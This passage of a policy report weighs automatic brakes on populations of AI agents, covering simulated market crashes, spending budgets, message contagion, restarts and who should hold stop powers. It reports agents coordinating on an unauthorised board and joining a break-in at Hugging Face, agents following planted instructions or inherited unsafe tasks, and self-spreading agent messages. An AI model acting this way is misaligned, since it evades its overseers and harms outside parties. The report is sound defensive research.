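The budget limits only what the software charges, so it fails if the charges are too low. When charges were half the correct amount, actual losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, with no warning in the accounts. Charges four times too high were safe but let through only 5% of the value that agents wanted to spend. A company would notice overcharging quickly because its agents would stop getting work done, but it might not notice undercharging until the losses arrived.

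The most worrying trigger makes agents buy together and also makes their orders harder to reverse. A shortage might do this if suppliers stopped accepting cancellations. In the simulation, average recovery fell from 75% to 25% during the surge. An order that the software charged at 52 cents on the dollar then lost 75 cents on average, and actual losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the surge helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten was no better than never detecting the change.

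The budget can therefore act before losses occur, but it can still depend on detecting a surge in time. The safest alternative is to count every order against the budget as if recovery were always poor, which would block even more orders on ordinary days.

Records of real language-model agents support the assumption that a shared trigger leads to similar actions. *The Irreversibility Budget* analyses 38,452 runs from two public collections of agent tests. In one collection, researchers had planted the same malicious instruction where agents working on different tasks would read it. On average, 84% of the agents that shared an instruction took the same outside action, such as a payment or a deletion. The records give no evidence on the size of the losses.

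### What the simulated markets leave out

In Wang and Saxena's market, the value traders always know that the share is worth $100 and keep buying whenever the price is lower. This makes a freeze on the agents look safe, because the value traders are always there to restore the price. In a real market, some of those buyers could be agents that read the same false news. When Ross and colleagues gave their simulated traders misleading comments, the proportion of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

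The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on the assumed depth of the market, meaning how many shares it can absorb before the price moves. Wang and Saxena's figures are for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were needed to crash the price in every run. That is about 1% of the AI trading agent accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those 1,500 agents would all have to hold the same stock and make decisions like those of the tested models.

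Results like these can change greatly depending on how the traders are assumed to behave. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, found crashes in 17.6% of runs when a language model suggested the settings for traders' behaviour, but in only 0.8% when they drew those settings at random from broad ranges. They did not test a brake on agents.

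The agents in both tests are also too simple to anticipate a brake. Wang and Saxena's trading agents follow fixed probabilities, and the purchasing agents place orders at random. A more capable agent might sell as soon as it expected a freeze, or reserve budget it did not yet need. Neither simulation can measure this magnet effect.

Real agents may be less synchronised than the simulated ones. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own interval between decisions, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, although 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. Mixing all three models helped much less, because all three sell in response to the headline, and 200 agents crashed the market in 92% of runs.

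A later simulation also found that varying the agents' rules and timing helped more than varying their models. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, modelled AI agents that manage savings in a market of 20 shares, using price data from 1990 to 2022. The agents' opinions are random numbers with a set correlation rather than the output of a language model. Many agents also follow automatic rules, such as selling when prices become more volatile or halving a client's investments after a 15% loss.

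Kohli measured the severe five-day falls that the agents themselves cause and that occur 1% of the time. Spreading clients across more model providers changed these falls by only 0.2%, because differences of opinion mostly moved money from one share to another. Three measures together reduced the falls by 63%: giving clients different settings for the automatic rules, spreading trades over several days, and adding a breaker on the agents' participation in the market. In the simulation, these measures had no measurable cost for clients.

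The same work suggests an index that could trigger a brake. It is based on the agents' combined trading, public share returns and an estimate of how far trades move prices. In simulated economies that Kohli had not used to build it, the index explained 56% of the variation in later severe falls, while the concentration of model providers explained none. A platform could calculate the combined trading from totals, without examining any client's account, but the index has not been tested in a real market.

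## Brakes on messages that spread between agents

In a market crash, agents act together because they respond to the same price or headline. Agents can also influence one another directly, through messages, shared files and half-finished work. An agent that would rarely come up with a forbidden shortcut itself may follow one that another agent presents as the agreed plan, and then pass it on.

A brake on messages would slow contact between all agents when traffic between them rose sharply. Like Hewlett-Packard's throttle on computer worms, it would work without identifying what was spreading. A filter needs a description of what to block, and an unsafe plan can look like ordinary work.

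### How an unsafe plan gains followers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests shared ideas on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an inquiry by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and more than 50 posted within a few hours of the first message. About 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

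OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents adopted goals from one another, although some refused to take part. An earlier board had existed on the same internal service, which heavy agent activity brought down on 4 July. The staff who handled the outage did not know about the board. Rebuilding the service wiped it, but agents had set up another by 8 July.

The load on the service was therefore a warning that didn't depend on anyone reading the messages. A brake triggered by that load could have slowed the agents' exchanges and everything else they did there, though they might have moved to another channel. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff don't need a full explanation before they pause the activity, but the alerts concern particular harmful actions,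 so this is not a population-level brake.

The incident prompted a study by the Chinese company Tencent in September 2026. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites the METR and Redwood inquiry's figure of more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. It then tests how readily an agent continues an unsafe course of action that it did not start.

The test has 20 workplace scenarios, such as approving a software release or handling a refund. In each, the agent can take a prohibited action or a safe alternative. It receives either a normal task, a direct request to do the harmful thing, or a half-finished task whose history already leads towards the harm. These are the shares of scenarios in which each model carried out the prohibited action:

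| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent's good behaviour on normal tasks, and even its refusal of direct requests, therefore did not reliably predict what it did with inherited work. But Wu and colleagues ran each model through each scenario only once per condition, and finding no harm in 20 tasks is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 14%. They also used a modified model to write the unsafe histories instead of collecting them from real failures. They tested only a single handoff, so they did not show a self-sustaining outbreak, in which each agent that adopts a plan passes it to others.

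Even very rare failures can start an unsafe plan spreading between agents. If an agent starts an unsafe plan once in 100,000 decisions, 1,000 agents that make 1,000 decisions each will start about ten. How far each plan spreads depends on how many agents it reaches, how many of those adopt it, and how quickly somebody stops it.

### The threshold for an outbreak

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the mathematics of epidemics to model how messages spread between agents. They built a self-spreading message in an isolated laboratory and used its measured success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. In their model, each infected agent contacts k others per cycle of interaction, each contact with a clean agent infects it with probability p, and people or programs clear a share γ of infections per cycle. Cleared agents can be reinfected.

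Suppose 1,000 agents out of a very large population are infected. Each infects k × p others, so the total rises to 1,000 × (1 + k × p). Clearing a share γ then leaves 1,000 × (1 + k × p) × (1 − γ). The outbreak neither grows nor shrinks when the two factors multiply to 1, which gives the threshold:

k × p = γ / (1 − γ)

Zhang and colleagues use continuous rates, with ln(1 + k × p) for growth and −ln(1 − γ) for clearance. Setting the two rates equal gives the same threshold.

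With p = 0.5 and k = 5, if operators clear 5% of infections per cycle, k × p must fall below 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Contacts therefore have to fall from 5 per cycle to about 0.1, or one every ten cycles, which would stop nearly all cooperation. If operators clear half of infections per cycle, the limit is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so contacts only have to fall to 2 per cycle.

The second figure depends on how quickly repair finds new cases. If repair misses agents infected in the same cycle, the threshold becomes k × p = γ, and contacts must fall to 1. The figure of 0.1 hardly changes.

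Applied to p = 0.5, the model gives these results for different strengths of brake:

| Contacts per cycle | Cycles for 1 infection to become 1,000 (γ = 0.05) | Long-run share infected (γ = 0.05) | Long-run share infected (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 96% | 45% |
| 2 | 11 | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 20 | 87% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 77% | 0% |
| 0.1 | Never | 0% | 0% |

If operators clear only 5% of infected agents per cycle, a brake that cuts contacts by nine tenths still leaves about three quarters of the agents infected in the end. But the outbreak takes 40 cycles to reach 1,000 agents instead of 6. If operators use the extra time to raise the clearance rate to just over 20%, the outbreak dies out. Without the brake, they would have to clear more than 71% per cycle. The brake therefore mainly gives operators time for repair, and makes a modest repair effort sufficient.

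Zhang and colleagues' projections are similar. Their measured success rates ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across five models. With five contacts per cycle, infection settled at 95–97% of agents when the clearance rate γ was 0.05 and at 37–58% when it was 0.5. With one contact per cycle and γ at 0.5, the infection died out. They conclude that frequent cleanup alone cannot contain an outbreak and that agents need isolation that prevents an infection from lasting. That holds for the clearance rates they tested, but their formula predicts that clearing more than about four fifths per cycle would work against even the most susceptible model.

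They expect real outbreaks to be slower than their projections because busy channels dilute a harmful message, people may notice it, and agents have different settings.

### Agents that do not mix evenly

In the model, every agent has the same number of contacts and meets the others at random. Real networks have hubs, such as a coordinating agent that deals with hundreds of others.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents that meet in pairs and try to agree on one of two words. The agents' choices follow probabilities measured from four language models. In populations of 10,000, the researchers added agents that never change their word and counted how many it took to overturn an established choice. On the network with the largest hubs, the median number needed was 3% of the population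 when these agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest links. For most of the models, estimates that assumed any two agents were equally likely to meet overstated how robust the population was on a network.

Agreeing on a word is much simpler than adopting an unsafe plan, but the result matters for the allocation rule. In this network, the hubs had about 55 links on average and the least connected agents about 4. A brake that halved everyone's contacts would leave the hubs with about 27. A flat cap of 4 would cut the hubs' contacts by 93% and barely affect the least connected half of the agents. The operator wouldn't need to know which agents were hubs. But nearly half of the agents had between 6 and 35 links, and they would also lose at least a third of their contacts.

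A mild reduction in links may achieve very little. With the QwQ model, agents with 16 links each took at most 1.8 times as long to agree as agents that could meet anyone. With 4 links, they took up to 12 times as long. Agents using two of the other three models also took longer to agree as links became fewer, but Llama agents sometimes agreed faster.

A cap on each agent's total deliveries is safer than a cap on each conversation. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that extra links help an error spread if each link carries a fixed amount of traffic. If each sender instead has a fixed total to divide among its recipients, the number of links doesn't affect the threshold at which errors spread. On a shared board, one post can reach every reader, so the brake would have to limit how often agents read as well as how often they post.

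### Rates that change during an outbreak

A constant p means that the tenth agent to recommend a plan is no more persuasive than the first. Niu and colleagues' small test with six copies of Grok 4.3 fits this assumption. When they raised each agent's links from two to five, the average number of neighbours that accepted a planted false claim rose from 0.67 to 1.67, but the share of contacted neighbours that accepted it stayed at one third. However, the agents had a reliability score for each report and followed the scores exactly. The figures also come from the first round, in which each neighbour heard the claim from only one agent.

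In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, varied that number, and measured how likely the agent was to accept the forecast too. The probability followed an S-curve, staying low for the first few endorsements and then rising steeply. A plausible forecast had an even chance of acceptance when 3 expert peers endorsed it, but it needed more than 9 endorsements if the peers were unreliable. Some agents with trusting instructions accepted a claim from a single peer, while sceptical ones never did.

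If unsafe plans spread in the same way, an early brake would work better than the epidemic model predicts, because few agents would hear the plan often enough to adopt it. A late brake would work worse than predicted, because many agents would already have received several endorsements of it.

The shape of the curve also makes it harder to choose whom agents may still contact. In simulations with 30 agents, a claim reached 67% of them on average when their neighbours were also linked to each other, and 43% on a more random network with the same number of links. Tight groups supply the repeated endorsements that a doubtful agent needs to be persuaded, so a brake that let agents talk only to their usual teammates could help some plans spread. However, Passaro and colleagues found that populations in which agents kept the same partners usually took longer to agree than those whose partners changed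 constantly. The two studies use different tasks and networks, so neither settles which contacts a brake should cut first.

Agents don't recover at a constant rate either, and they may not recover during a pause without help. Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that would never give up the claim, waited until the whole population believed it, and then removed that pressure, but the belief remained. Their experiment did not cut contact between the agents, so a pause might have had a different result, and both models they used were small. Zhang and colleagues' agents never removed the infection by themselves.

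If people have to clear the infections, their capacity limits the size of outbreak they can control. A team that can reset 200 agents per cycle clears 20% of 1,000 infections but only 2% of 10,000. In the example with 0.5 contacts per cycle, that team can barely keep an outbreak of 1,000 from growing and will lose control of a larger one. The brake therefore has to act before there are too many infections for the team to control.

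### The cost to useful cooperation

Links between agents spread correct answers as well as errors. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), six GPT-3.5 agents answered exam questions together. The researchers made one agent give a wrong answer and measured its influence on the group's answer, adjusted for the agent's number of links. This influence was up to 19% lower when the agents formed a chain than when all of them were linked. But when the researchers gave one agent the right answer, linking all the agents raised its influence by 10.5%. Groups with a moderate number of links answered most accurately.

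Niu and colleagues calculate when a network can be accurate and also safe, meaning that errors die out. Suppose each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time, and each takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. An agent needs 16 neighbours for its vote to be right 90% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, agents adopt a third of the errors they receive, and errors die out as long as each agent has fewer than 25 neighbours. A network where each agent has 16 to 24 neighbours then meets both requirements. If agents adopt two thirds of the errors, the limit drops below 13 and no network meets both.

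A brake that cut these agents to 5 neighbours would reduce their accuracy to about 76%. The real loss might be smaller, because the calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes, and language models often make the same ones.

Other defences have a similar drawback. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, found that measures that reduced the spread of malicious instructions also tended to make agents collaborate less well. A brake that acts only during a surge would have this drawback only while the surge lasted, but none of these studies tested a brake that starts and stops in response to an aggregate signal.

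Slowing every message also delays warnings. Some of OpenAI's agents used the board to object to what other agents were doing, and a brake would have delayed those objections too. Operators could avoid part of this problem by sending corrections and stop orders through a separate channel that agents can read but not write to.

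## Restarting agents and the harm a brake can do

Work keeps arriving while a brake holds agents back, so the heaviest load may come when the operator releases them. Suppose 10,000 agents each produce one task a minute, and a marketplace pauses them all for ten minutes. When the pause ends, 100,000 tasks are waiting. The marketplace can process 12,000 tasks a minute, but 10,000 new ones arrive every minute, which leaves room for only 2,000 old ones. Clearing the backlog therefore takes 50 minutes. If the marketplace could process only 11,000 tasks a minute, it would take 100 minutes.

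### Why releasing everyone at once can fail

The 50-minute figure is based on agents sending each task once and waiting for the answer. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, measured what happens when agents don't do this. They used simulated calls to load a server running a small language model to 60% of its capacity. They then raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, which left about three minutes of work in the queue, and returned it to 60%.

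When clients sent each call only once, service returned to normal after eight or nine minutes. When they instead gave up after two minutes and retried up to three times, the server delivered none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge. Four attempts per call had turned a load of 60% of capacity into 240%, so the overload sustained itself (a metastable failure).

Dropping abandoned calls at the server did not restore service either. Each retry joined the back of a queue about two minutes long, so the server typically started work on it less than half a second before the client gave up again.

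Other controls did restore service, but they differed in how many of the calls made during the surge eventually got an answer:

| Control | Service recovered within 12 minutes | Surge calls answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Refuse most retries | Yes | 51–54% |
| Cap the server's queue at 100 calls | Yes | 41% |
| Cap the queue outside the server and serve the newest calls first | Yes | 93–94% |
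| Connect each retry to the original call if it is still in progress | Yes | 100% |

The last method suits agents best because a missing answer can ruin a long task, but nearly half of these answers took more than two minutes. The method requires every retry to carry the same identifier as the original call, and OpenAI's standard client software did not add that identifier automatically.

In the marketplace example, the 100,000 waiting tasks would take more than eight minutes to clear. If agents give up after two minutes, the marketplace can answer only about the first 24,000 in time, and the agents retry the rest.

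### Releasing agents in stages

A staged release keeps the queue short by holding most of the old tasks outside it. The marketplace could give each waiting task a random return time within the next hour. About 1,670 old tasks would then arrive each minute alongside the 10,000 new ones, which is just within capacity. The release would take a little longer than 50 minutes, but few tasks should time out.

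The random delays have to be long enough to spread out the backlog. Zhang and Wang's clients already waited a random 0.25 to 3 seconds before each retry, which was far too short for several minutes of work. One part of Google Cloud had no suitable random delays in June 2025. According to Google's account, which its customer Ventrata reproduces, restarting programs overloaded a database table they all relied on. Engineers had to throttle the restarts, and one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

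*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes the same failure with language models. When the main provider failed, 100 conversations moved at once to a fallback that accepted 15 requests a minute. The refused conversations all retried exactly two seconds later, and kept doing so until the system crashed. Pandey and Singh recommend random delays that grow to 30 seconds. However, their successful test used a different fallback provider, and 100 conversations each retrying every 30 seconds would still send 200 requests a minute, well above the original fallback's limit of 15.

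Operators also need a reliable measure of load before each stage. The standard counter in Zhang and Wang's server software missed a third to half of the work on prompts, because it counts a prompt only when the answer begins. An operator relying on it could release more agents onto a server that was already full.

### Tasks that are out of date

Some waiting tasks are no longer worth doing. If each agent's ten tasks are the same price check repeated every minute, only the latest one matters. Dropping the others would reduce the backlog to 10,000 tasks, which the marketplace could clear in five minutes. The marketplace could drop outdated tasks automatically if every task had an expiry time.

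Other tasks are still useful but rely on old information. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) describes an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 1:05 p.m. for dinner at 8:30 p.m. At 6:40 p.m. the grid operator announces works that will cut the restaurant's power that evening. In one set of invented cases like this, later news made 64% of decisions wrong, so models that never received it were right only 36% of the time. When a simple text search passed relevant news to the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 97% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 99%.

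If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds after time t is e^(−λt). For a price that changes once an hour on average, the probability is 85% after ten minutes and 43% after 50 minutes. The surge that triggered the brake may make prices change faster than usual, which would lower both figures.

Agents may not check again when they need to. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, compared models' decisions about when to repeat a lookup with people's preferences. Even with a time stamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, where random guessing would score 50%. Newer models may do better, but it is safer for the software around an agent to make it recheck the price, the stock and the user's permission.

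That check should come immediately before the action. The AWS outage of October 2025 began because a program checked that it had the newest set of network addresses, ran into long delays, and then overwrote a newer set with its own outdated one. AWS also reports that credentials expired on some of its data-warehouse machines during the outage. Automated software tried to replace the machines, but no replacements could start, and the resulting backlog lasted about 14 hours beyond the main disruption.

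*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* (2026) describes a pause that saves an agent's state and can hold a risky action while the system rechecks the agent's authority. But the design also lets an agent resume when a time limit runs out. If thousands of agents stopped together with the same limit, they would all restart together.

An agent may also not know whether an order it sent just before the pause went through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking the outside record before retrying reduced repeated actions, though this fails if the record is out of date. An idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated order and carry it out only once, also offers protection. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the right key after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when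 the prompt called a second, unsuitable key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models were right every time. Software that attaches the key automatically would avoid these errors.

### How agents respond to a refusal

Engineers designed rate limits for people, who usually wait after an error, and for programs with fixed retry rules. An agent can also look for another way to finish its task. The practitioner article *Load Shedding Was Built for Humans. Agents Amplify the Storm You're Shedding* (tianpan.co) warns that agents with the same settings retry at the same moment. When those retries fail, the agents turn to other services, which may not be ready for the extra load. The article gives no measurements.

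An experiment supports the claim about switching. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 300 cases in which a tool failed and a substitute was available. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the substitute in 76–78% of cases, retried in 0.7–5.7%, and almost never declined to continue. The test counts switching as good planning, which it usually is for a single agent. The figures may understate how often agents retry, because an agent's software can retry several times before the error reaches the model.

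Such retries multiply when services depend on one another. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit for a chain of d services in which a share p of requests fails and each caller retries up to n times:

maximum amplification = ((1 − pⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − p))ᵈ

In a chain of three services with up to three retries at each step, traffic to the last service can grow to 2.85 times its normal level if 30% of requests fail, and to 6.59 times if half fail. A brake that refuses more requests can therefore increase traffic.

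Telling agents what to expect seems to help. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when all its tools worked, but 49% when a tool returned an error that a retry would have fixed. A prompt that warned about failures raised this to 75.5%. The warning helped less when the tool failed permanently, raising success from 27% to 39.5%. A halt message that states the reason and the length of the wait might help in a similar way, but these tests did not include one.

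### Activity that moves elsewhere

When a brake at one service refuses a request, gateways such as LiteLLM and OpenRouter automatically send it to another model provider. This is useful if the second provider has room, but otherwise the redirected requests can overload it.

Suppose marketplaces A and B each receive 10,000 tasks a minute and can process 12,000. A's brake admits 6,000 and refuses 4,000. If three quarters of the refused tasks go to B, B receives 13,000 a minute and its queue starts to grow. If B has no brake, agents could also continue there with whatever A had stopped.

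One remedy is for A to send B a halt message so that B lowers its own limits. Competitors would have to agree to this, and B gains customers by staying open. Another is for A to include in its refusal an instruction to suspend the whole task instead of trying elsewhere. According to tianpan.co, a few platforms are experimenting with error messages that recommend an action, but most software ignores them. Deployers could make their own agents obey such messages.

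### Tripping the brake on purpose

An attacker can use a brake to stop everyone else. Suppose the marketplace's brake trips at 20,000 tasks a minute, twice the normal traffic. A seller whose rival is holding a one-day sale could run 10,000 agents that place worthless requests and close the market for part of the day. An intruder could trip a brake to halt a company's security agents before a break-in. Attackers can misuse route flap damping in much the same way.

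The marketplace could limit how much any one owner adds to the trigger signal. If it counts at most 100 tasks a minute from each owner, the seller needs 100 verified identities instead of one. A real surge from many households with one agent each would still count in full. The marketplace would then need a separate cap on large deployers, because the signal would miss most of a surge from any one of them. Refundable deposits would make false requests more expensive, and slowing traffic instead of halting it would give the attacker less to gain.

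### Agents that protect other systems

A general pause may stop agents that people rely on for safety. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that monitor networks, respond to break-ins and detect fraud. If a pause covers these agents, an attack already under way can continue with less resistance.

Agents may also take over the first response to technical failures. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a blog post by Hochstein (2026), discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who runs a company in this field. Tane wants agents to investigate and repair outages, and to call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Pausing these agents would stop both the repair and the call for help. A simple timer would still alert a person when an agent stops reporting, provided the timer doesn't depend on the agent's model or host.

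Operators can exempt protective agents from a brake and reserve capacity for them, but an exempt agent can cause harm, as AWS's automatic health checks did during the 2025 outage. Exempt agents therefore need their own limits and a separate off switch. They would also be attractive targets, because an attacker who took one over could keep acting during a halt.

### Weighing false trips against missed ones

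Suppose each pause costs $50,000 in delayed work and prevents a $2 million loss if the danger is real. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 50,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 2.5%. A brake that trips by mistake 26 times for every real emergency is still worth using, because 1 in 27 of its pauses, or 3.7%, responds to real danger. If a badly managed restart doubles the cost of each pause, the required chance rises to 5% and the same brake loses more than it saves. Restarting agents more smoothly therefore makes it worthwhile to use a more sensitive brake.

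Operators can estimate the number of false trips by running the brake in shadow mode, where it records when it would have acted but stops no agents. Even after 90 days without a false trip, the true rate could still be as high as about one a month, at 95% confidence. To estimate missed trips, operators can add artificial surges to a copy of the data. If the brake catches all of 60 varied surges, its miss rate for surges of that kind is probably below 5%. Neither method measures how agents respond to a halt.

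The marketplace could run a partial test by pausing a random 5% of agents for ten minutes and comparing them with the rest, counting retries, duplicate orders and tasks that moved elsewhere. But the pause would hold back only 5,000 tasks, less than half a minute of work, so it would not show whether a full restart would fail. In Zhang and Wang's tests, all three models recovered, despite retries, from a surge that left a backlog of 54 seconds of work, but none recovered from one that left 182 seconds.

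A full drill is safest when traffic is low. If only 2,500 new tasks arrive each minute, a ten-minute pause leaves 25,000 waiting, just over two minutes of work. Some tasks would time out, so the drill would also test how agents retry. Even if agents attempted every new task four times, they would make only 10,000 attempts a minute, so the marketplace could still recover. The drill should include releasing the brake, which operators may have practised least. After the 2025 outage, AWS began building tests for the recovery that its engineers had had to improvise.

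## Who should set, trigger and release a brake

When a brake pauses 10,000 agents, their owners lose time and money. The brake also affects sellers and customers who never agreed to it. Somebody needs the authority to impose these burdens, and that authority consists of five powers: setting the threshold, requiring companies to install the brake, triggering it, releasing it, and reviewing the event afterwards.

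One organisation could hold all five, but it would be judging its own decisions. A marketplace, for example, might set its threshold so high that it never lost a sale to the brake, and after a false trip it would rarely conclude that it had been wrong.

### How grids and exchanges divide the powers

In North America, the standards body NERC writes the rules for load shedding, and the energy regulator FERC approves those that apply in the United States. Under NERC's standard PRC-006, regional planners design the automatic scheme. They must show by simulation that it would halt the fall in frequency even if an isolated area were short of a quarter of the power it needed. Local power companies must install relays with the planners' settings. The planners reassess the design at least every five years, and they have a year to study any event in which an area splits off and its frequency falls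 far enough to trigger the scheme.

The relays trigger load shedding in a sudden emergency, but in a slower shortage, such as the one in Texas in 2021, the grid operator decides whether to trigger it. NERC's operating standards require the operator to act, or instruct others to act, to keep the grid reliable. A local company must obey those instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible.

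Operators need a duty to shed load because they will be blamed for cutting off a city, and may be tempted to wait in case the grid holds without it. On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio did not shed load as their lines failed, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that shedding about 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron in time might have prevented the blackout. It recommended protecting operators from lawsuits if they shed load under approved guidelines.

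The operator also decides when to release the brake. After the disturbance on the British grid in August 2019, the energy regulator Ofgem found that UK Power Networks, a regional company, had begun to reconnect customers before the national operator asked it to. Reconnecting early could have endangered the recovery, and the company paid £1.5 million into a fund for consumers.

US stock exchanges write their own rules for trading halts, but the market regulator, the SEC, publishes the rules for comment and must then approve them. A computer applies the thresholds, and trading resumes automatically after a halt triggered by a 7% or 13% fall. The exchanges and trading firms then have six months to send the SEC a review of the halt.

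The SEC also has emergency powers under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act to suspend trading in one security for up to ten business days. It can stop all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days, but it has to notify the president, who can overrule it. In September 2008 the SEC used these powers to ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) in about 800 financial companies. The SEC's chair, Christopher Cox, said a few months later that the costs of the ban appeared to outweigh the benefits.

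| Power | Load shedding in North America | Market-wide trading halt in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Regional planners, under NERC's standard | Exchanges, with the SEC's approval |
| Requiring installation | NERC and FERC | SEC |
| Triggering | Relays, or the operator in a slow shortage | A computer, or the SEC in other emergencies |
| Releasing | Grid operator | Automatic after 15 minutes, except after a 20% fall |
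| Reviewing | Planners, NERC and FERC | Exchanges and trading firms, then the SEC |

In both systems, people set the rule in advance and a machine applies it, so nobody has to decide during a crash whether a 7% fall is serious enough to halt trading.

An automatic brake works only if staff leave it switched on. In the early hours of 8 March 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled in just over an hour. The exchange had automatic price bands, but the fairly junior staff on duty suspended them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that the suspension sped up the rise and that the exchange had not trained those staff to recognise such conditions. It fined the exchange £9.2 million in 2025.

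### Where nobody can order a stop

On the open internet, no organisation has the authority to require all agents to have identities, enforce a shutdown across deployments or set rules for the whole population. Reid and colleagues call this the "absence of convening authority". Any rules bind only the companies that choose to adopt them, and a deployer that expects to lose business because of a brake has little reason to do so.

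According to Reid and colleagues, most of the components of a wider halt already exist. Exchanges can stop trading, software registries can withdraw a bad release, and emergency response teams coordinate defences against cyberattacks. The operators still lack clear legal cover for a halt and a forum in which to combine these methods. Competition law could be a further obstacle, because rival marketplaces that agree on when to refuse customers may look like a cartel. A regulator could reduce that risk by approving the agreement in advance.

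The gap would matter most if an agent gained the ability to copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, because no organisation could then enforce a stop on all the copies. A deployer can limit how many copies its agents start and how much they spend, but only beforehand.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose to create the missing authority in software. Agents from different owners would join an economy that runs on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls. People would set basic rules that agents could not change, including the thresholds for freezing activity. Agents would write the rules for particular tasks, ordinary software would carry these out, and people would judge disputes. Every agent would be traceable to a human owner. If people did not respond to a warning, the software would still freeze the suspect work.

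This design separates the powers clearly and has an automatic fallback. But the freeze responds to signs that a particular piece of work has gone wrong, so it would not stop a surge of correct orders. The design also assumes that most owners are reasonable and covers only agents whose owners have joined.

### Seven candidates

The ratings below are judgements about how each candidate would perform today.

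| Candidate | Knowledge | Speed | Reach | Conflict of interest | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own agents' tasks | Seconds | Its own agents | Loses work by stopping | Its customers |
| Model provider | Requests to its models | Seconds | Agents that use its models | Loses revenue, may favour its own agents | Customers and some regulators |
| Platform | Traffic and stock on its own service | Seconds | Agents that use the service | Loses sales, may hinder rivals | Users and competition authorities |
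| Industry body | Members' combined reports | Slow, unless it automates the rule | Its members | Large members may dominate | Its members |
| Sector regulator | One sector, often with a delay | Hours or days | Firms it supervises | Political pressure | Courts and legislature |
| National AI authority | Developers' incident reports | Hours or days | Companies under national law | Political pressure | Courts and legislature |
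| International body | What its members share | Weeks or longer | Nobody directly | National rivalries | Member governments |

Deployers and model providers can act quickly, but they don't always know what their agents are doing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the July break-in a week after it happened. In the technical report, OpenAI (2026) maintains that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The company had therefore built a suitable detector but was not relying on it where these agents ran. An outside rule requiring brakes to be installed would have to cover research systems as well as products.

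Platforms are best placed to trigger a brake, because they can measure the strain on their own services and slow every agent that uses them. They are less suited to setting the threshold, because a marketplace that sells its own shopping agent could choose a rule that slows rivals' agents first. Some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These restrictions may protect customers from fraud, but they could also stop an agent from moving a customer's savings to a bank with a better rate.

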